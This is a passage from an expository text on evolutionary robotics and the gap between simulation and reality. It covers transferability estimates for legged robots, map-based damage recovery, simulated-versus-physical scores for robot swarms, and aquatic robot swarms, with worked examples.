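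The failure Jones describes in most detail was mechanical and had nothing to do with the program. About two weeks before the design had to be final, the team spread test dirt on a floor and ran the latest prototype over it, but the robot left the dirt where it was. Earlier prototypes had seemed to clean well. Jones put crushed cereal on a glass table and watched the brush from below. He had thought the bristles carried dirt around to the bin, but they flung it in all directions, and some of it bounced back onto the floor. Extending the cover behind the brush gave the bristles a second chance to pick up that dirt, and the robot was cleaning again a day or two before the deadline. The faulty prototype would have passed a test of the controller alone, because it still drove over the whole floor.

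## Four- and six-legged robots in Paris: estimating where a simulator can be trusted

Sony's researchers evolved AIBO's gait without a simulator. A group at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris used one, along with about ten trials on a real robot to estimate which simulated results could be trusted. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) presented the method. The group later used it on a six-legged robot that had to walk in many directions, or with a broken leg.

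### The gaits that scored best

The first robot had four legs and eight motors. Its controller had only two adjustable numbers, the angle around which the joints swung and how far they swung (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013, *Crossing the Reality Gap*). A gait's fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

The researchers evolved gaits in the simulator ten times and ran the winner of each search on the robot. In simulation the winners covered 1,294 millimeters on average, with a standard deviation of 55. On the robot they averaged 411, with a standard deviation of 425. Distances can't be negative, so a spread this wide means at least one winner walked about 800 millimeters or more while others walked much less. The simulated scores were nearly equal, so they were little help in predicting which gaits would work on the robot.

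With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could survey the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator had four main groups of high-scoring gaits, while the robot seemed to have only one. In one corner of the range, gaits did very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. Yet many other gaits covered more than 900 millimeters in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Evolution selected gaits only by simulated distance, so it could not favor the ones that also worked on the robot.

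Mouret and colleagues mainly blame the simulator's model of contact with the floor, which couldn't reproduce slipping accurately. Gaits that keep the robot off balance make this worse, because small errors grow. Jakobi's remedy would have been to vary the contact physics at random between trials. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much, a choice that is especially hard for legged robots. Jakobi's own walking robot worked because he left most of the contact physics out of his simulation.

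### Predicting the error of an untested gait

A controller's transferability is how closely its behavior on the robot matches its behavior in simulation. For the four-legged robot, Mouret and colleagues compared the path of the robot's center in the two. If *s*ₜ is its simulated position at time *t* and *r*ₜ its real position, the error is

*D* = Σₜ ‖*s*ₜ − *r*ₜ‖²

A small *D* means high transferability. Measuring *D* for every gait would take too many robot trials, so the program estimates it from the distance the simulated robot covers, the average height of its center and the direction it faces at the end. For example, simulated robots sometimes leap unrealistically when they hit the ground, and a few trials on the real robot are enough to show that gaits with a high average center don't transfer.

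The search combines these estimates with ordinary evolution:

1. The simulator runs a population of 40 gaits and records the three descriptors for each.
2. Every 20 generations, the robot walks with the gait that differs most from the others, and cameras record its path.
3. The program calculates *D* for that gait and updates its estimates for all the untested ones.
4. Evolution breeds from gaits that offer a good combination of simulated distance and estimated transferability.

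After 200 generations, the program discards every gait whose estimated transferability is below a threshold set by the user. It then picks the remaining gait that travels farthest in simulation.

A new gait's estimated error is a weighted average of the errors measured so far, with more weight on tested gaits whose descriptors are closer to its own. Suppose, as a simple example, that the error is the difference in distance covered and the robot has tried two gaits. A bouncing gait covered 130 centimeters in simulation and 40 on the robot, an error of 90. A low shuffle covered 95 in simulation and 90 on the robot, an error of 5. Each tested gait's weight is one divided by the square of the distance between its descriptors and the new gait's. A new gait 1 unit from the bouncing gait and 3 units from the shuffle then has an estimated error of (90 × 1 + 5 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9), or about 82 centimeters.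 The table gives the same calculation for four new gaits.

| New gait | Units from the bouncing gait | Units from the shuffle | Simulated distance (cm) | Predicted error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 125 | 82 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 110 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 85 | 48 |

Gait D is worse than B and C on both counts, so evolution can drop it. The other three are reasonable compromises because no gait beats any of them on both counts. If the user accepts errors up to 20 centimeters, the program picks B, which should cover at least 96 centimeters on the robot if the prediction is right. Gait A goes farthest in simulation but might cover only 43 centimeters on the robot. With a stricter limit of 12 centimeters, the program picks C, so the result depends partly on the error limit the user chooses.

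Mouret and colleagues argue that it is easier to use the robot trials to predict where an existing simulator fails than to predict the real distance directly. A model that predicts distance would have to learn the physics of walking from a few trials, whereas a simple rule, such as distrusting gaits that move the legs too fast, may be enough to predict the simulator's failures.

Their comparison supports this argument. On the real robot, gaits from the transferability approach walked significantly farther than those from any other method they tried. Cully and Mouret (2013) report in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* that these gaits covered about 1.2 meters in simulation and 1.1 on the robot, after 11 physical tests. Models that predicted the real distance directly did not do significantly better than evolution on the robot itself with 20 tests. Ten adjustment steps on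 the robot improved the best gait from simulation, but the results were still much worse than those from the transferability approach.

The researchers repeated each method at least ten times, so the results are unlikely to be luck. But they chose an easy problem, with two numbers to set and many good gaits. The approach also gave up some speed, since the best gaits covered about 1.5 meters both in the simulator and on the robot. A second experiment, based on Jakobi's T-maze, gave similar results with a wheeled robot and a neural network. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later applied the approach to a small humanoid in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (2013).

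The method is more informative as validation than a single successful transfer because it estimates which simulated results are reliable. However, a weighted average can't exceed the largest error it includes, so the formula will underestimate the error of an untested gait that fails worse than anything the robot has done so far. A search for low predicted errors also favors gaits whose errors the formula underestimates, much as Sony's search favored gaits with lucky scores. The chosen gait therefore still needs its own trials on the robot.

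The robot trials also cover only the floor and the machine used in them. The same approach can predict performance in other conditions if researchers treat a trial in a few settings as the quick test and a trial in many settings as the slow one. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, applied it this way. Swarm designers sometimes save robot time by replacing the robot with a second simulator, called a pseudo-reality.

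### Hundreds of gaits from one search

A robot that only walks straight ahead isn't much use, but evolving a separate controller for each direction would take too long. Cully and Mouret noticed that a search for a straight gait tries and discards many gaits that turn. They kept these in a behavioral repertoire, a collection of controllers indexed by what each makes the robot do.

The six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 24 numbers described each gait. Each gait ran for three seconds, and the program indexed it by where on the floor the robot ended up. The program added a gait to the repertoire if its endpoint was far enough from those of the stored gaits. It could also replace the nearest stored gait with a better one. When the new gait's estimated transferability was poor, the program compared the two on transferability alone. Otherwise it kept the gait that left the robot facing along its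 path, so that a planner could run one gait after another.

The researchers ran the search five times. Each run took about two and a half hours and included 60 three-second tests on the robot. The runs produced a median of 375 gaits. To check the predictions, the researchers divided the area the robot could easily reach into 30 regions. From each region, they took the gait with the best estimated transferability and ran it on the robot. The median distance between the predicted and actual end points was 13.5 centimeters.

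This is a large error for walks of about 20 to 60 centimeters. Cully and Mouret consider it acceptable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the imprecision of the onboard camera that measured the distances. A planner can also correct for it by choosing each new gait from the robot's actual position. But every repertoire contained a few gaits with very large errors, in regions where the estimate was wrong. The median doesn't reflect these errors, and a planner that used one of these gaits near a staircase could send the robot over the edge.

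Cully and Mouret estimate that a typical repertoire has 100 to 150 usable gaits. A median of 217 gaits had a predicted error below 15 centimeters, and more than half of the gaits they checked did stay below that limit. The estimate is probably too high, because they checked the gait with the best prediction in each region, and the rest are likely to be less accurate.

Producing so many gaits made them less accurate. When the researchers evolved a single gait for one target with 20 robot tests, the median error was 4.5 centimeters. At that rate, 60 tests would produce only three gaits, but this would be the better approach for someone who needs a robot to reach a few places precisely.

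### Walking with a missing leg

Damage also creates a reality gap, since a simulation of the intact robot doesn't accurately model a robot with a broken leg. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) used this gap to guide recovery in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*. Gaits that rely on the broken leg do much worse on the robot than in the simulation, so the algorithm learns to predict large errors for them. It then favors gaits that don't need the leg, such as ones that hold it in the air, without having to identify the fault. Recovery took 25 robot tests and 20 minutes, and the resulting gaits were substantially better than those from the three other methods tested in the paper.

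Most of the 20 minutes went on searching for new gaits after the damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did this search before the damage, building a large repertoire of gaits. They describe a gait by the fraction of time each of the six legs touches the ground. Rounding each fraction to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types of gait. The repertoire, which they call a map, holds at most one gait of each type.

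A program called MAP-Elites fills the map in simulation, using a model of the undamaged robot on flat ground. It starts with 400 random gaits, each described by 36 numbers. It then picks a stored gait at random, copies it with a few random changes and simulates the copy for five seconds. The copy goes into the map if it is the first gait of its type or is faster than the one already stored. Cully and colleagues repeated this 40 million times over two weeks on a 16-core computer and ended up with about 13,000 gaits. Researchers now use similar programs to collect different ways learned policies fail.

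Keeping one gait of every type makes the search more effective, because a small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another. After 20 million simulations, the gaits in the map averaged 0.22 meters per second. The same number of random gaits filled only 55 percent of the map, and the best gait of each type averaged 0.06 meters per second.

### How a few trials update the map

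When the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount, it stops and starts trying gaits from the map. The first is the one with the highest simulated speed. After each trial, the program compares the real speed with the simulated one and corrects its predictions for similar gaits. For a single trial of gait *a*, the new prediction for gait *x* is very nearly

*p*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *a*) [*r*(*a*) − *m*(*a*)]

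where *m* is the speed in the map and *r* the speed on the robot. The factor *k* measures similarity. It is 1 when the two gaits are the same type and falls toward 0 as they become less alike.

Suppose the map contains only three gaits, with simulated speeds of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.30 meters per second. The robot tries the fastest and reaches only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.30. The second gait is the same except that one leg is on the ground for a quarter less of the time. With Cully and colleagues' settings, *k* is then about 0.75, so the prediction for the second gait falls from 0.38 to about 0.15. In the third gait, four legs each differ from the first gait by half of the time, and *k* is only 0.06. Its prediction falls only to about 0.28, so the robot tries it next, although it was the slowest of the three in simulation.

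The full program uses all the trials so far and gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when the robot has found a gait at least 90 percent as fast as the best remaining prediction, or after 20 trials.

Cully and colleagues built eight maps and tested each five times in six conditions, for 240 runs on the physical robot. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two sets of three legs.

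| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) | Range of the middle 90 percent of runs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.33 |

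In the four damaged conditions without a repair, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. Most runs fit the researchers' description of recovery in less than two minutes, but the slowest 5 percent took longer than 134 seconds.

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it was designed for an intact robot. A comparison in simulation better shows where the improvement comes from. After 17 trials, the full method reached a median speed of 0.26 meters per second. Trying gaits from the map at random reached 0.21, while adjusting the 36 numbers directly, without the map, reached only 0.04. Most of the benefit therefore came from having thousands of varied, good gaits in advance, and the updates added a smaller but useful gain.

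Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials, but others could have stopped earlier with a gait too slow to be useful. The stopping rule compares a gait with the best remaining prediction, not with the speed the robot needs. If every gait in the map did badly, the predictions would fall until a very slow gait met the rule. The measured speeds show that this was rare in these conditions, but an engineer would need to add a minimum speed before relying on the method.

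### What the map leaves out

The robot's trials barely correct the predictions for gaits unlike any it has tried. In the example, the third gait's predicted speed still came almost entirely from a simulation of a healthy robot. This does little harm during recovery, because the robot tries a gait before settling on it. But after eight trials the map isn't a reliable guide to the other 13,000 gaits, and someone who used it to list what the damaged robot could do would often be wrong.

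The researchers also had to choose how far the result of one trial spreads across the map. With their setting, a trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10 percent of the map. Halving the setting leaves every other gait unaffected, and doubling it changes 80 percent. Simulated tests with narrow settings rarely finished within 20 trials, while those with wide settings finished quickly but could rule out good gaits that the robot had never tried.

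Someone also has to choose how to classify gaits. Cully and colleagues tested ten other descriptions in simulation, such as the robot's tilt or the energy each leg used, and even picked measures at random. The median speed after 17 trials was never more than 17 percent below the original, and they conclude that the choice isn't critical. The slow runs suggest more caution. When gaits were classified by ground contact, 95 percent of runs reached at least 0.19 meters per second, but when they were classified by the share of the robot's weight on each leg, that threshold fell to 0.08.

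An experiment with a robot arm shows what can happen when the description leaves out something important, in this case the arm's posture. The arm had eight joints and had to drop a ball into a bin 10 centimeters across. For each place the gripper could reach, its map stored only the posture that bent the joints most evenly. The researchers tried 14 kinds of damage, with 15 runs each. The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs for the other two. In those two cases, the postures that would have worked were too different from the ones in the map. An arm can usually reach the same place in many ways, and a map with one posture per place discards the alternatives that a stuck joint may require.

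The method also assumes that some behaviors of the healthy robot still work after the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) discusses a later method that uses the same kind of map, and points out that the assumption holds mainly for complex robots such as humanoids and many-legged robots. A two-wheeled robot with a dead motor has few working behaviors to choose from.

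Finally, a damaged robot typically has to try several unsuitable gaits before it finds a good one, with a median of eight trials. Some kinds of damage made the six-legged robot flip over during a trial, and the program scored those gaits at or near zero. Flipping over was acceptable on a laboratory floor, but a heavier robot, or one on a slope or near people, would need a way to rule out dangerous gaits before trying them.

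## Robot swarms in Brussels and Lisbon: checking simulated scores against physical robots

The Paris group had to predict how one robot would move across a floor. In a swarm, many robots share a space and respond to one another, with no central controller. They usually all run the same program. An engineer can know that program completely and still not know what the swarm will do, because the program describes only how one robot behaves.

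Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used an especially short program in *Simulate Less, Expect More*. Each robot has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is in front of it. The robot drives forward at a constant speed, turning one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't. At some speeds and turning rates, nine robots form a rotating circle. At others, simulated robots scatter to the walls, or collide and jam.

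The reality gap can also grow as robots interact. If one robot's left wheel is slightly slow, the robot may arrive too late for a second robot to detect it. The second robot then turns differently and meets a third at a different time, which changes later encounters too. A designer can't list these encounters in advance, so many researchers use artificial evolution in a simulator to find the program, with a fitness score for the whole group.

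### Nine ways to evolve a network

In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues at the Université libre de Bruxelles tested how well simulated scores hold up on real robots. They used 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 centimeters across that sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and the positions of nearby robots. They gave the swarm five missions in a walled arena of about 5 square meters.

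| Mission | What the robots should do | What counts toward the score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Time robots spend on the more crowded area |
| Homing | Gather on a black area across the arena | Robots on it after 120 seconds |
| Foraging | Travel between black "food" areas and a white "nest" | Round trips in 180 seconds |
| Shelter | Enter a white area with walls on three sides | Time robots spend inside |
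| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct passes minus wrong ones |

Nine of the design methods evolve neural networks with 25 inputs and two outputs, one for each wheel. The simplest, EvoStick, connects every input directly to both outputs, so evolution has only 50 connection strengths to set. The others use more advanced search algorithms, and some add hidden units or let evolution change the network's structure.

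A tenth method, Chocolate, assembles its controllers from ready-made modules. The modules are six behaviors (explore, stop, go toward the light, go away from it, approach other robots and move away from them) and six conditions for switching between behaviors, such as reaching a black floor. People wrote these modules once, without a particular mission in mind. A search program picks up to four behaviors and the conditions for switching between them, and tunes the settings. For comparison, the researchers included a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns for a random time.

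Each design method produced ten controllers for each mission, using 200,000 simulation runs per controller. The simulator included sensor and motor noise and random starting positions. The researchers then ran each controller once on the real swarm and kept every result, including those of 450 evolved networks.

In simulation, all nine kinds of network did significantly better than the random walk and about as well as Chocolate's controllers, sometimes better. On the physical robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The few differences among the nine in simulation also disappeared on the robots, so the simulated scores were no use for choosing among them.

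Chocolate's scores fell too, but by much less. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) reports a later test on two of these missions. When moved to the robots, EvoStick's controllers lost an average of 81 percent of their simulated score, while Chocolate's lost 29 percent.

### Was the simulator at fault?

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, which occurs when a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't recur elsewhere. Here the training data came from a simulator, and the networks seem to have adapted to peculiarities of the simulated robots.

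Films of the trials suggest some of the differences between the simulated and real robots. The simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, while the real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. The simulated robots were also identical and moved in orderly circles. Real e-pucks differ slightly from one another, and some of their paths were squashed and irregular. Both problems got worse where the robots were crowded.

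The researchers argue that the simulator was nevertheless reasonably accurate, because the random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality, and Chocolate used the same simulator and did well on the robots. These results are good evidence that the networks were more vulnerable than the other controllers, but weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. A robot on a random walk turns away from whatever it meets, so it spends little time pushing against walls and other robots, where the simulator was least accurate. The networks probably failed because the simulator modeled contact poorly and they had evolved to depend on that model.

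Improving the friction model would therefore probably have helped. Hasselmann and colleagues doubt that such repairs would help much, because a correction based on the failures of particular controllers may not work for other missions or robots. They recommend instead making the design method less able to exploit simulator errors.

Chocolate does this by limiting the search to choosing when the robot uses each of six existing behaviors, so the search can't produce a way of moving that works only along slippery walls. Like Brooks's finished layers, the modules stay fixed while the rest of the controller changes. This also means Chocolate can't do a mission that needs a seventh behavior.

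The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the smaller search. Chocolate also contains human knowledge about how to make an e-puck approach a light or avoid its neighbors, which the networks started without. The missions suit Chocolate's modules, since all five involve a floor marking and three include a light. Members of the same laboratory had developed Chocolate specifically to withstand the reality gap. Its advantage on these missions is clear, but a restricted search with badly chosen modules might do no better than the networks.

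### A second simulator in place of the robots

When controller A beats B in simulation but loses to B on the real robots, researchers call it a rank inversion. This is worse than a general drop in scores, because if every controller lost half its score, an engineer could still pick the best one in simulation.

In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) of the Brussels laboratory reproduced the effects of the reality gap without any physical robots. They designed controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, where scores fell and some rankings reversed. The second simulator, or pseudo-reality, doesn't have to be more realistic than the first, as long as the controllers didn't adapt to it during design.

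Suppose two controllers for a foraging swarm get these invented scores:

| Where the swarm runs | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator used for design | 100 | 80 |
| Second simulator | 45 | 66 |
| Physical robots | 20 | 56 |

An engineer with only the first row would choose A and get 20. The second simulator overestimates both controllers but correctly ranks B above A. A's steep drop between the simulators also suggests that A depends on something specific to the first one.

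The pseudo-reality that Ligot and Birattari built differs from their design simulator only in its noise. They tripled the wheel noise, made the robots slightly more likely to fail to locate a neighbor, and raised the light-sensor noise from 0.05 to 0.90. Light readings run from 0 to 1 and the noise can shift them up or down by that much, so the controller can learn very little from a single reading. Ligot and Birattari found these values by trial and error, stopping when the two simulators reproduced a rank inversion already seen in real robots. That experiment had only two missions and two design methods, so the same settings might not have worked for anything else.

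### Predictions for 1,021 controllers

The 2022 study by Ligot and Birattari tested this on a much larger scale, using 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had already run on real e-pucks. Eighteen methods had produced the controllers for 45 missions, and people had written some of them by hand. Most controllers had run only once, so the collection contained 1,385 robot runs.

They compared several ways to predict each controller's real score. The usual way is to run the controller again in the simulator used to design it. Another is to run it in the pseudo-reality from 2018. They also tried simulators with noise levels drawn at random from set ranges, taking either the score from one such simulator or the median score from up to 500.

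Their error measure, for a predicted score *p* and a real score *r*, is

error = ((*p* − *r*) / *r*)²

For controller A in the invented example, the design simulator's error is ((100 − 20) / 20)², or 16. The second simulator's error is about 1.6. An error of 1 means the prediction was either twice the real score or zero.

They also counted how often each predictor picked the better of two controllers, and calculated the regret, which is the share of the better controller's real score lost by picking the worse one. The regret is zero when the choice is correct. Choosing A over B gives a regret of (56 − 20) / 56, or 0.64.

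| Predictor | Median error | Better controller picked | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator used for design | 1.0 | 47% of pairs | 0.26 |
| Fixed pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 54% | 0.22 |
| One random pseudo-reality | 0.41 | 51% | 0.24 |

The fixed pseudo-reality was clearly the best at predicting scores, but its typical prediction was still off by about half the real score, since the square root of 0.26 is 0.51. It had only a small advantage in picking the better controller, a choice a coin toss would get right about half the time. Using 50 random simulators lowered the median error to about 0.30, and using 500 was no better.

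The averages combine types of controller with very different errors. The median error was about 0.1 for controllers made from modules, with any of the three predictors, and slightly lower for those written by people. For evolved networks, it was almost 26 in the design simulator, 1.0 in the fixed pseudo-reality and 1.58 in a random one. An error of 26 corresponds to a prediction about six times the real score. The measure exaggerates failures when the real score is very small. For example, a swarm that makes two round trips instead of a predicted twelve gets an error of 25. But even the best predictor was unreliable for evolved networks, where prediction is most needed.

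Comparisons between pairs of controllers had a similar limit. When the two were of different kinds, such as an evolved network and a controller built from modules, the fixed pseudo-reality picked the better one 67 percent of the time and the design simulator 51 percent. When both were of the same kind, all three predictors were right only 45 or 46 percent of the time. Ties may have lowered these figures, because some missions are scored in whole numbers and the published formula doesn't specify how to count a tie. Either way, the second simulator was fairly useful for choosing between kinds of controller but no help in choosing among controllers of the same kind, such as ten evolved networks.

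Even if the second simulator predicts real scores better, designing controllers in it did not clearly change how much of their score they lost on physical robots. Ligot and Birattari used EvoStick and Chocolate to design controllers in it for two missions, then ran them on 20 e-pucks. EvoStick's controllers lost 86 percent of their simulated score, compared with 81 percent for those designed in the original simulator. Chocolate's lost 25 percent, compared with 29 percent for those designed in the original. Neither difference is larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

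This is the strongest evidence for the overfitting explanation. It shows that the second simulator predicted well because evolution had had no chance to exploit it, not simply because it was a better model of the world. An engineer who repeatedly modified controllers to raise their pseudo-reality scores would overfit them to that simulator too, and would need a third one for an unbiased test.

### Ten boats near the Tagus

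Evolved networks have also worked outside a laboratory. For *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), Duarte, Costa and colleagues built ten 60-centimeter boats for about 300 euros each. Each boat had a compass and a GPS receiver, and broadcast its position every second to others within about 40 meters. They tested the boats over four days in Lisbon, in a partly enclosed body of water connected to the Tagus. Winds blew at 15 to 40 kilometers per hour, and the boats drifted at 0.2 meters per second, twice as fast as in the simulator.

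The simulator moved the boats according to measurements from one real boat and left out waves and the physics of water. It added random variation to motor speed, sensor readings and current, and the number of boats and their starting positions changed from trial to trial. The researchers ran evolution ten times for each task and selected the three best controllers. They tested most of these on eight boats.

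| Task | Test on the water | Agreement with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Follow a target that moves 40 meters every minute | Close for all three controllers |
| Dispersion | Spread out until the nearest boat is 20 meters away | Worse: error of about 1 meter in simulation, at least 2 on the water |
| Clustering | Gather from random positions into one group | One controller better, one worse, one similar |
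| Monitoring | Keep covering an area of 10,000 square meters | Better than simulated in all three areas tested |

The dispersion results include a milder form of the Brussels problem. All three controllers did about equally well in simulation, but on the water one had an average error of 2 meters and the other two were considerably worse. The simulated boats held their positions by moving slowly in small circles, but the real boats made larger circles and wandered off. The better monitoring scores also came from an error in the simulator, since some real boats were faster than the simulated ones and covered more water.

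Overall, the boats did much better than the e-pucks, even though four of the nine Brussels methods also used NEAT, the algorithm that produced the boats' networks. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Fitness fell sharply if any two boats came within 3 meters of each other, so good controllers avoided contact, and contact was something the Brussels simulator had modeled badly. The boats also received one another's positions by radio, while the e-pucks had to estimate them with noisy sensors. And an error of 2 meters matters little when the target distance is 20 meters. However, Duarte and colleagues didn't test a random walk, so their scores don't show how much of the monitoring result, for example, depended on evolution.

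They also tested whether the swarm could cope with changes in its size. In a 15-minute monitoring run with eight boats, they removed four after 5 minutes and added two after 10. Coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats, so the remaining boats kept working but didn't make up for the missing ones. In a dispersion test, four boats drove into the middle of a group of four that had already spread out. The first four moved apart, and all eight settled into a wider arrangement, even though no boats had joined partway through a trial during evolution.

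Other faults were unplanned. Motors often cut out temporarily, leaving a boat stationary or turning in circles, and position readings were often wrong. At times the fastest boat was 0.6 meters per second faster than the slowest, compared with 0.1 in simulation. Duarte and colleagues report that none of this seriously affected the swarm as a whole. They didn't systematically cause faults and measure the effects, so the trials don't show how many failures the swarm could tolerate.

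Each homing controller had only one four-minute run, and the clustering and dispersion controllers had three each. A single success is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95 percent. The trials are best read as evidence that evolved swarms can work on open water in a moderate wind. The controllers had no way to deal with passing vessels, a problem the researchers say must be solved before practical use.

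### Robots that are worse in simulation

Vega and colleagues, who studied the rotating circle, measured the speed, turning and sensing of a few wheeled robots, then deliberately made their simulated robots less capable, with larger errors and a smaller field of view. They argue that a behavior that emerges even under these conditions should also emerge on the real robots.

The researchers mapped the speeds and turning rates at which nine simulated robots formed a circle, and chose a point in the middle of that region. At that setting, nine real robots formed a circle on their first attempt. The researchers then compared the map with the real swarm at nine settings. The real robots matched the map at five of them and did better than predicted at the other four.

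The argument assumes that a handicap always makes a behavior harder. This is plausible for a weak sensor but not always true of noise, which one of the Sussex light seekers came to depend on. The method can also reject robots that would have worked. Vega and colleagues gave up on two other types of robot because their handicapped simulated versions never formed a circle, and concluded that the real ones had no chance of doing so. But their map also predicted failure in four cases where real robots did better.

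In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues used the same process to look for behaviors that nobody had specified. Their controller has only four numbers: a speed and a turning rate for when the robot detects another robot, and a second pair for when it doesn't. Evolution favored controllers whose behavior differed most from anything seen so far, as judged by a neural network that compared videos of the simulated swarm. Each search tried 5,000 controllers and returned ten representative ones.

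The researchers first ran eight real robots, which cost about 80 dollars each, and fixed the problems they found. They added bumpers because colliding robots jammed, and replaced a sensor that missed half the robots at 25 centimeters. They limited the speed to 9 centimeters per second because faster robots didn't detect others in time. In the simulator, they raised the friction until collisions looked like the real ones.

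The searches produced 60 controllers, half of which showed a recognizable group behavior (gathering, spreading out or forming a rotating circle). Of these 30 controllers, 20 worked on the real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. In a comparison using a simulator without most of these corrections, the search returned 18 controllers, of which 4 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three. That simulator also produced two behaviors that never worked on the robots, sliding along the walls and a looser rotation with many head-on collisions. Both depended on frictionless contact, as did some of the movements of the Brussels networks.

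The difference is large enough to justify measuring the robots first. The figure of 27 is less impressive than it looks because a controller that works only half the time has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The researchers also judged by eye whether the group behaved as expected.

In a successor study, *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), Vega, Mattson and colleagues map the conditions under which a behavior is reliable instead of looking for new behaviors. They vary the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of their vision, then simulate each combination several times and record how often the behavior appears. The results give a behavioral envelope for the simulated swarm, so if two robots fail to start, an operator can check whether the rest are still within it. The researchers have so far made only preliminary checks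 on real robots.

Later work has found simpler reasons why swarms behave differently on new hardware. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same code on tabletop robots, flying robots and human-sized wheeled robots. In one behavior, the group repeatedly spreads out and contracts. A cycle took 12.0 seconds on the tabletop robots, 26.9 on the flying ones and 7.6 on the wheeled ones. The program counts control steps instead of seconds, and the wheeled robots ran 21 steps per second while the flying ones ran 5.9. That accounts for almost all of the difference between those two. An engineer could have found this by reading the code and checking the computers' speeds, without running any trials.

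Robots' built-in safety features can also change how a swarm behaves. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), robots learned group behaviors from demonstrations in a simulator that didn't include the real robots' collision protection. On the real robots, this protection made them slow down, turn away or stop farther apart. Most behaviors were still recognizable, and scores on one mission improved, but one policy meant to spread the robots out made them gather instead.

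### How many robot tests a predictor could save

Researchers disagree about how much physical testing swarms need. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) argues that behaviors will have to be both searched for and validated on physical robots, because swarms are too complex and chaotic for behaviors to transfer directly from a simulator. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) uses simulation to test whether its controllers cope with new environments and larger swarms. It argues that large physical experiments are impractical, while simulated ones are safe, cheap and exactly repeatable. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) used both methods, simulating 8 to 48 robots and running 8 real ones, so its results for larger swarms come only from simulation.

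Ligot and Birattari expect that predictors will never replace robot experiments but could greatly reduce their number. An engineer could use a second simulator to drop weak ideas early, or to stop evolution before it overfits. The second simulator could also replace some of the robot trials in the Paris group's transferability approach.

Their data support using a second simulator to reject controllers, but not to approve them. A controller whose performance collapses when the noise changes is a poor candidate for a real robot, and checking for this takes little effort. A controller that passes may still fail on a real robot, because both simulators can share a mistake. The Brussels pseudo-reality changed only the noise, so its robots presumably slid along walls as easily as those in the original simulator. A few trials on real e-pucks would reveal that problem, but more runs in either simulator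 would not.

Results from physical tests may also not hold when the hardware changes. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) produced 120 controllers with EvoStick and Chocolate, half for e-pucks and half for a robot about three times as large with equivalent sensors. In simulation, EvoStick outperformed Chocolate on the original robots but did worse when the controllers were swapped between robots. On the physical robots, both methods performed worse after the swap, and EvoStick's performance dropped more. Controllers designed for a robot worked better than those transferred from the other one.

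In *Towards applied swarm robotics*, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) call this the deployment gap and warn that controllers developed on very simple laboratory robots may fail on robots built for real work. They also report that nobody had yet used a robot swarm commercially or industrially, so no swarm had gone through the kind of product approval that AIBO's gait passed.

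## Proofs about behavior-based missions and swarms

The robots in a swarm meet in a different sequence every time they run, so even many trials sample only a few of the possible encounters. A proof can cover all of them, but it needs a model of the controller, a model of the robots and their surroundings, and an exact statement of the property to be proved.

### Checking every path

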